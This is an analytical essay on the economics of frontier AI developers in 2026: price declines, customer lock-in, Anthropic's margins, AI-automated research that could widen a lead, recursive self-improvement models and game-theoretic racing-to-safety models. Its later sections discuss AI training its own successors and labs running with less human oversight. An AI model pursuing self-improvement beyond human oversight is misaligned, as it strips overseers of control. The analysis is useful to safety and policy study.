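Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated how fast the lowest price of reaching a given score fell over three years on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

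A 13-fold drop in price doesn't show that profits are falling, because costs may have dropped as much. The timing of the price drops is better evidence of competition. Just after a model first reaches a given score, the price of getting that score falls by 66% a quarter, but two years later it falls by only 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors and better technology bring the price down. But technical progress might also be fastest just after a breakthrough, which could produce the same pattern.

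Leading developers make some of the price cuts themselves. Both models in the GPQA comparison, for example, came from OpenAI. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier developers' models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, blog post, 2026).

Leading developers lose less when open models get cheaper than when they get more reliable. In the original example, cutting the open model's price from $1 to $0.10 would lower the most a customer would pay for the closed model from $2 to $1.10. The customer would still pay $1 more for the closed model because avoiding the open model's extra failures is worth that much. The premium disappears only if the open model fails as rarely as the closed one, or if failures no longer cost the customer anything.

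### How business customers choose

The most detailed evidence on buyers comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines public data from the marketplace OpenRouter with records of which models companies used on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenRouter's customers are mostly start-ups and app developers, and nearly half of its recent use was for programming, so its market shares don't represent the whole economy.

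During 2025, the number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85. Almost all the newcomers offered open models, while the number of developers offering closed models stayed at ten from April. Many companies can host the same open model, and the number of hosts rose from 27 to 90 in about a year. Open models were about 87% cheaper than closed models of equal measured ability.

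Most customers nevertheless kept paying for closed models. Open models' share of the text processed on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as xAI's cheap, closed Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers may care about brand, privacy and customer support. Open models' share has since risen above half, but customers there still spend more on closed models.

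Closed developers also avoided an overt price war in 2025. They usually kept each model at its launch price and charged about the same for its successor. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models, compared with 10.5% for open models. Customers mostly got more capable models for the same money, and the average price of input text stayed near $1 per million tokens all year.

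Comparing hosts of the same open model is the closest thing to a direct test of the Bertrand argument, since they sell identical weights. Demirer and colleagues compared such hosts on the same day and estimated that a 1% higher price reduced a host's use by 1.11%. If buyers saw the hosts as interchangeable, a slightly more expensive host would lose nearly all its business.

Taken literally, the estimate implies that a host would maximise its profit by charging ten times its cost. (The standard formula for the best price is cost × e / (e − 1), where e is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%.) A host of a model that anyone can download couldn't do that for long, so the estimate probably reflects how slowly buyers react from day to day. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices between them. Still, customers don't move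 instantly to the cheapest seller, even when the model is the same.

Customers move quickly to new models. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60% of the market, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point during the year. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, found that use of a new model rises rapidly and settles within weeks.

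Much of this movement is between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Customers seemed to choose Anthropic first and a particular model second. The comparison covers only 20 days on either side of the launch, which is too short to show whether customers would stay if Anthropic fell behind for a year.

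The Azure records are weak evidence that companies spread their work among suppliers, though they are sometimes cited for it. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those companies did over 90% of their work on one model, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others. OpenAI's models were also the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a company using two models often had just one supplier.

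Few buyers need the best model for everything. On the index that Demirer and colleagues used, the best available model scored above 0.7 in December 2025, but models that scored about 0.6 or less handled 90% of the text on OpenRouter. On average, programmers chose the most capable models and translators the least capable. This fits the price-ceiling example, since a subtle bug can cost a company far more than an awkward sentence. A developer's premium therefore depends on a fairly small set of demanding customers.

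### Anthropic's margins

Anthropic's finances are the best evidence against the idea that models are already commodities. In the first half of 2026, its revenue rose 1,300% from a year earlier to $16.28 billion, while the cost of generating tokens for customers rose 135% to $2.4 billion, according to Kahn. These figures imply that the cost of serving customers fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to about 15 cents. A developer's margin would not widen that much if it were selling a pure commodity.

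The margin looks much thinner once research is included, because Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on developing models. In the table below, first-half revenue comes from Kahn, second- and third-quarter operating results from Rijo, and third-quarter revenue from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). First-quarter revenue is the figure Anthropic gave investors, as quoted in Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture*. The last column uses figures from the investment research firm Sacra and counts computing for both research and customers. Second-quarter revenue and the other first-quarter figures are calculated from totals for longer periods.

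| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss | Revenue per $1 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | – | loss of about $1.7 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second | $11.5 billion | 139% | profit of $974 million | $2.08 |
| Third | $16.95 billion | 48% | loss of $567 million | $1.72 |

Sacra's total for computing in the first half is $8.9 billion, less than the $9.7 billion Kahn gives for research computing alone, so the first-quarter ratio is rough. The third-quarter ratio is more reliable, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) also puts Anthropic's computing costs for that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

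Headlines about Anthropic's profits can understate or overstate how well the business is doing. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and other financing. Mowshowitz explains that the notes became more expensive on paper because the company's shares had risen. He also cites a Bloomberg report of an 11% operating margin in the third quarter, but that adjusted figure leaves out some costs. Under standard accounting, the margin was about −3%.

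Narayanan and Kapur note that SemiAnalysis attributes developers' high margins to a shortage of computing power. The Bertrand argument assumes that each seller can serve the whole market. If every developer is using all its chips, one that undercuts its rivals attracts customers it can't serve, so prices can stay well above cost. Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage will end as companies build more data centers and make models more efficient. If they are right, the margins of 2026 are a poor guide to what developers can earn later.

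### How quickly growth can slow

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew 48% in the third. At the second quarter's growth rate, third-quarter revenue would have been about $27 billion instead of $17 billion. The slower rate is still extraordinary for a company of that size.

Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown came partly from Anthropic's models declining in quality relative to competitors' models. He says users disliked several Claude Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and that Anthropic's data retention terms put some customers off Fable. He also mentions a claim that business use tends to dip in that quarter, and expects growth to pick up again. One quarter of data isn't enough to separate these causes. If quality was the main one, Anthropic's pricing power depends on keeping its models more capable than its competitors'.

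Customers had also begun to question their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consulting firm Bain found that, after the companies invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Bain sells advice on such problems, so its survey is not firm evidence. But OpenAI's Sam Altman called companies' concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

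A developer's revenue can change quickly because customers commit to little of it in advance. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut back or leave with limited or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. But Anthropic's own computing commitments run for many years.

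Anthropic has responded by offering lower prices per token to companies that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. This trades some of its current margin for more predictable revenue. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut prices more generally.

### What might keep customers from leaving

Suppose two closed models are identical, but switching from one to the other would cost a company $60,000 in staff time and testing. If the company expects to run 100,000 more tasks, its current supplier can charge up to 60 cents more per task than the rival without losing it. This lock-in lets a developer charge more even without a more capable model. But the rival can offer to pay the $60,000, and developers competing for new customers may offer early discounts worth much of what they hope to earn from them later.

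Garicano and Saa-Requejo think switching costs are close to zero for a plain request to a model, because a company only has to change a setting. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, but a company gains nothing directly when other companies use the same model.

Agents and tools can make it harder for customers to switch developers. A company that uses Claude Code or ChatGPT's business features trains its staff to work with them and designs its procedures around them. Narayanan and Kapur call Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, perhaps the first major product designed to work like a colleague rather than a tool. An agent that has worked with every team for two years might hold information about the company that nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapur compare it to an employee the company can't fire. But if open standards let different agents use the same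 connections to a company's software, a rival's agent could replace it more easily.

A developer may also hold a customer's conversation history, uploaded documents, custom instructions and tests. A customer that can't export these has to rebuild them if it switches to another developer. But much of the most valuable data is in business systems run by companies such as Salesforce and SAP. Those companies have strong reasons to keep control of it, and some also sell AI services.

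Long contracts are a weaker form of lock-in because buyers can anticipate them. Narayanan and Kapur expect experienced purchasing departments to insist on the right to take their data with them, and point out that competition authorities can easily spot restrictive terms. A contract also only postpones the choice, since the customer can compare models again when it ends.

Usage data could produce a more durable advantage. Google's search engine improved as people used it, and the improvements attracted more people. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will work as well for AI, because business customers usually keep the relevant data and forbid developers to train on it. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's study of competition in generative AI, likewise found little sign of the data loops that worried regulators in search and social media. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that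 coding may be an exception. Narayanan and Kapur add that a developer needs only one willing customer in each industry to get started.

Habit can also keep customers from switching. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so many users protested at losing its personality that the company brought it back. Businesses may stay with a familiar model because they can't easily judge the quality of advice or writing, even after paying for it. They rely on reputation, as they do with lawyers, so they are less likely to leave for a small discount.

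Companies with established products have an advantage in distribution because they can add AI to what they already offer. Microsoft can include its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google can include Gemini in its office software and on Android phones. A customer who already pays for the bundle sees the AI as free, so Claude or ChatGPT has to be good enough to justify a separate subscription.

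Cloud platforms give Anthropic access to many customers but may not stop them from switching to other models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models alongside other developers'. A company that keeps its data on Amazon's cloud may find it hard to leave Amazon but easy to replace Claude with another model there, in which case the lock-in benefits Amazon.

None of these mechanisms has yet protected a developer whose model stayed clearly worse than its rivals' for a long period. Agents that hold a company's working knowledge seem most likely to do so, but they are too new for anyone to have measured how often customers replace them.

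### Who keeps the profits

Narayanan and Kapur agree with Garicano and Saa-Requejo that selling access to models is a bad business in the long run, but they disagree about whether the developers can get out of it.

Both pairs draw on history. Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that needed heavy investment and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Like Buffett, they use airlines as an example. Flying transformed the world economy, yet airlines typically keep only 2 to 4% of revenue as profit. Garicano and Saa-Requejo use the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but EMI had put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead of imitators, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

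Anthropic in 2026 resembles EMI more than an airline. Airlines earn little on each ticket, but Anthropic earns a lot on each token and spends it on the next model. If it stopped developing new models, its margins would be very high for a few months, until rivals matched its last release.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that developers are caught between customers who can leave at once and suppliers who face little competition. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips will go from 9% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2025 to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. The customers are organisations that put AI to work. A tax authority, for example, may already have a model that can spot suspicious returns, but it still has to justify each decision in law and handle the appeals. A slightly better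 model doesn't help much with that, so most of the gain from AI goes to whoever can reorganise the work.

Narayanan and Kapur reply that this treats the developers as if they only sold models, when they are moving into products and services. Software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because their customers find it hard to leave. Cloud computing began as rented hardware and became profitable in a similar way. Companies spend far more on wages than on software, and developers could earn a share of that wage spending by selling agents that do whole jobs.

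This route requires OpenAI and Anthropic to beat Microsoft, Google and others at selling business software, where those companies have much more experience. Narayanan and Kapur recognise the difficulty, but they also worry that if the developers succeed, customers would pay more and new competitors would find it harder to enter the market.

One of their calculations overstates the revenue needed. They estimate that recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of infrastructure investment over five years, at a net margin of 5%, would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. But companies deduct depreciation on their equipment before calculating net profit, so this counts the investment twice. If depreciation made up half of all costs, revenue of about $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion a year would be enough. That is still at least 25 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, though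 many other companies would earn part of the total.

Narayanan and Kapur expect prices to approach the cost of running models once training stops producing large improvements. Until then, a developer with a better model can charge more for it. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, which fits their theory, but Anthropic's serving margin has widened. The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that the developer with the newest capability has temporary pricing power and spends most of the proceeds on the next training run.

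Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle-sized powers jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, so that no developer could raise prices too far. In the original example, if the open model failed 40% of the time, the closed model's developer could charge up to $4, twice the previous limit. A publicly funded model would therefore protect customers with simple tasks much better than those for whom mistakes are expensive.

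### Who can do without model profits

Google and Meta can pay for frontier research with advertising revenue, and Google can also use revenue from its cloud business. They can lose money on models for years if their managers think AI will protect or improve the rest of the business. Google can gain when models are cheap, because cheap models make its search engine, office software and cloud more useful. If Google sold Gemini at cost, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to match the price or offer something clearly better.

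Microsoft and Amazon are rich enough to do the same, though neither has built a model that is among the very best. xAI can draw on SpaceX, and DeepSeek can draw on the hedge fund that backs it. But a wealthy parent company can also reduce its support. SpaceX decided to rent much of xAI's computing power to Anthropic, and an unprofitable division always has to compete with profitable ones for money.

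OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so they depend on customers and investors. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover computing costs of nearly $40 billion a year, its rate at the time, for about three years with no revenue. But Epoch AI estimates that those costs are growing fourfold a year, and at that pace the money would last only about 15 months. Anthropic could therefore survive a bad year of sales, but probably not while spending enough to stay at the frontier. Any computing or staff time that it reserves for safety has to come out of the same budget.

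## Whether AI-run research can widen a lead

A developer that spends so much to stay at the frontier would be in a stronger position if each model made the next one easier to build. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October prospectus as making this the core of its business plan. The company calls it "closing the loop" and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do it. In a fully closed loop, an AI system would design and train its own successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

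No developer has fully automated its AI research, but AI systems already do much of the coding and experimenting at the leading companies. If this helps the leader more than its rivals, a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close.

### How a small lead could grow

A better model helps its developer write code, run experiments and find faults more quickly, so the next model arrives sooner and helps even more. But every developer can use AI this way. A lead grows only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's, and by enough to outweigh what the follower gains from leaks.

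Call the progress that a developer makes in one month without AI's help a standard month. Suppose AI multiplies the leader's pace by a and the follower's by b, and leaks give the follower another c standard months of progress each month. The gap then grows each month by

a − b − c.

Suppose a leader starts four standard months ahead and works at twice the normal pace, while the follower works at 1.2 times the normal pace and learns nothing from leaks. In a year, the leader makes 24 standard months of progress and the follower makes 14.4, so the gap grows from 4 standard months to 13.6. At the end of that year, the follower is at a level the leader passed 6.8 calendar months earlier, and it will need more than 11 calendar months to reach the leader's current level.

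If the follower can buy the leader's model after three months, and from then on also works at twice the normal pace, the gap grows to 6.4 standard months and stops there. The lag falls from 4 months to 3.2, because both companies now make 6.4 standard months of progress in 3.2 months.

The leader's pace may also keep rising. In the last row of the table, it is 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 times normal in successive quarters, and the follower can always buy the model the leader used a quarter earlier.

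| What the follower can buy | Gap after a year, in standard months | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.6 | 6.8 months |
| The leader's model after three months | 6.4 | 3.2 months |
| Each new model after three months, as the leader's pace rises | 10.9 | 3.1 months |

Leaks can also limit the lag, because a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. If leaks closed a tenth of the gap each month, the gap in the first example would level off at eight standard months, and the lag would end up at four months, where it began. AI-run research can therefore double the difference in capability between two developers without changing the number of months between them.

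### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three measures that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. Work counts as led by AI when the AI can do most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

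So Claude was grading Claude's contribution, and Anthropic has not said how often people would have agreed with the grades. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because more than 90% of the work was already at the level of collaboration or above, and a small improvement can move many tasks from collaborating to leading. None of the work was fully autonomous.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI estimates both the length of each task and its outcome. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and that the company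 counts only tasks whose outcome it can establish.

These are real tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the success rate on them is more informative than a benchmark score but harder to compare over time. As researchers come to trust their agents more, they give them harder work, which lowers the rate, but they also learn what agents are bad at and stop delegating it, which raises the rate. Neither company's figure measures how much sooner the next model will arrive, and the two can't be compared because 26% is a share of all research and 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks.

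### From code to research progress

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tried to convert the figure into research speed. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model of work with two ingredients, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by

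8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research depends on labor to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, an eightfold rise in code, which equates to 2.8 times the labor, multiplies the pace of research by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

Even 1.8 may be too high. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job, and researchers now write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa tentatively estimates from an earlier experiment that AI's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If so, researchers' output has only about doubled. Kwa settles on a 2.5-fold increase in output, which gives an overall speed-up of about 1.7 by the same formula. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

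Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. The median guess among 130 Anthropic employees polled in March 2026 was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. METR (2026) found that a survey Anthropic had cited in its February risk report was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools are much better now, but METR has struggled to repeat the test. It reported in February 2026 that many developers declined to join a newer experiment because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low.

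Deciding which experiments to run is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, the figure was 51%. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that the models are useful assistants but can't yet replace the researcher.

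### The doubling at Anthropic

The best evidence about overall progress comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal benchmark scores, interviews, and data on compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

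The published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

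If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, or between four and nine times once Cotra allows for some uncertainty. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's guess for today is about ten times. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times, which dates from July and counts only help with code, is much lower. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the link between faster labor and faster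 progress is.

A doubling in the pace of progress would have consequences under Anthropic's safety commitments. The threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic did not think its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, it told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

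According to the longer excerpt in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and on what it expects of its next models, and said that no current model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had once been slow to notice a large increase in its own research speed, and that this could happen again. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to advertise self-improving models, but this admission doesn't flatter Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed an early-warning threshold.

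### What could hold the speed-up back

Researchers most often cite computing power as the limit on AI-run research. An agent can propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each one still needs chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers had more ideas than they had chips to test them.

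AI-run research favours whoever has the most chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, the follower in the worked example could match the leader's pace by using about three times as much compute. Anthropic or OpenAI might therefore outrun a smaller company, but neither could count on outrunning Google. AI agents also run on chips, so the same hardware runs both the agents and their experiments. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

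Gains are also uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The tasks AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the project takes 0.8/10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of its former time, a speed-up of 3.6. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the speed-up would be only 5. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

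Rivals can also buy much of the advantage. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and any developer may imitate both. But the price is a bigger obstacle than it looks. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day by November. The companies that make the models don't pay list prices. At Anthropic's margins in the first half of 2026, a rival that buys Claude pays perhaps six or seven times what it costs Anthropic to run it.

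The leaders are speeding up together. If Anthropic and OpenAI both work at twice the normal pace, the gap between them stays the same when measured in months of normal-pace progress, but the trailing company needs only half as much calendar time to reach the leader's current position.

### Whether progress would feed on itself

The largest disagreement is about what happens once AI can do all AI research. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought modelled this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed a fixed supply of chips and examined whether better software alone could drive runaway progress.

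The answer depends mainly on a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling in efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so the time that it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.2, the middle of Forethought's range, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it nears some physical limit. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and progress slows down. Forethought's range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will.

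If r is above 1, a company that automates its research four months before its rivals could make years of progress in those four months. If r is below 1, its progress speeds up at first and then slows, which gives its rivals time to catch up.

The model may understate the need for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how four AI companies combined compute and labor. One version of the analysis suggests that researchers can largely substitute for compute. The other, which accounts for frontier experiments growing along with frontier models, suggests that they can't, in which case a large workforce of automated researchers would spend most of its time waiting for chips. Four companies are too small a sample to show which version is right.

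Forecasters still disagree widely about how soon AI will surpass human experts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. In a debate two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

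AI's record in mathematics is an imperfect guide to how much it could speed up AI research. AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but a proof needs no training run and a computer can check it. An idea for training frontier models may look good at small scale and fail at large scale, and finding out ties up chips for weeks. Even if Patel is right about when AI will match the best researchers, compute could still limit how fast a developer progresses.

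The companies' expectations are closer to Patel's. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. But Anthropic said in its November filing that it doesn't intend to let Claude develop frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible. A rival that accepted less oversight might then move faster.

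### Keeping the best model in-house

In the worked example, the gap is 13.6 standard months if the leader keeps the model internal and 6.4 if it starts selling the model after three months. A leader that expects AI-run research to matter therefore has a reason to keep its best model internal. Rivals can't buy an internal model or distill its answers, and they may not learn what it can do. The leader can also run its own research on the chips that would have served customers.

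A developer that keeps its best model for internal use gives up revenue, which OpenAI and Anthropic need to pay for chips. It could avoid this by selling its second-best model, if that model is still good enough to compete. This is harder when rivals are close behind, so withholding the best model suits a developer that already has a comfortable lead.

Outsiders would see much less of the race. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The steady acceleration appears only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Public tests are also becoming less useful for tracking progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI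 research are getting harder to measure.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but readers of its assessment can't check the most important parts. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said this was information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and it may well be right, since knowing which bottlenecks a leader has overcome would save a rival many failed experiments. But the more AI-run research works as a moat, the stronger the commercial reason to hide evidence that regulators would need. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

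### Whether any lead has widened

So far, no measured lead has clearly widened because of AI-run research. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which doesn't show whether Anthropic gained on rivals, since they may have sped up just as much. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes the company's own version of Epoch's index, but nobody has published a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models on the same tests.

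Public scores are consistent with faster progress at the frontier. The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 161 in the spring of 2026 to 174 in November, a gain of about 13 points compared with the seven or eight expected at its usual pace. Some of the difference could be noise, because the scores are uncertain. Anthropic's eight-point lead over Google in November could be the start of a widening lead, but such gaps also appear whenever one developer releases a new model before another.

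Moonshot's lag at release shrank between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its gap in capability may still have grown. Epoch's last full measurement of the gap between open and closed models, in points, ended in May, before Anthropic and OpenAI reported most of their gains from automation. A measurement covering the second half of 2026 would be a better test, though it would still miss models that the leaders have not released.

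## Models of how a lead affects safety

With or without AI-run research, the leading developers are only weeks or months ahead of their rivals. Whether a leader uses any of that time for precautions depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers have studied this with game theory since at least 2013. Their models are too simple to predict the risk from real systems, but they help show what must be true for a moat to improve safety.

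### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

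Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with probability s − D, so undercutting is worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Undercutting pays when

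s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to D/e without tempting the follower to undercut it. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and e = 0.4, its safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. To win in the second case, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3. Winning would then be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, undercutting would be worth 0.4 and holding back only 0.36, so the follower would undercut. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for the top team's safety.

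In that example, the leader gives up 0.5 to take precautions, although its lead is only 0.2. The follower could overtake it but prefers not to, because the extra risk of disaster would outweigh the benefit of winning. The e in the rule is the follower's enmity. The paper assumes both teams have the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's, so a leader with better intentions than its rival can't be any safer unless the rival's enmity changes too.

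### More teams and more information

Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is µ/(n + 1). With µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. This result supports the idea that barriers to entry help safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

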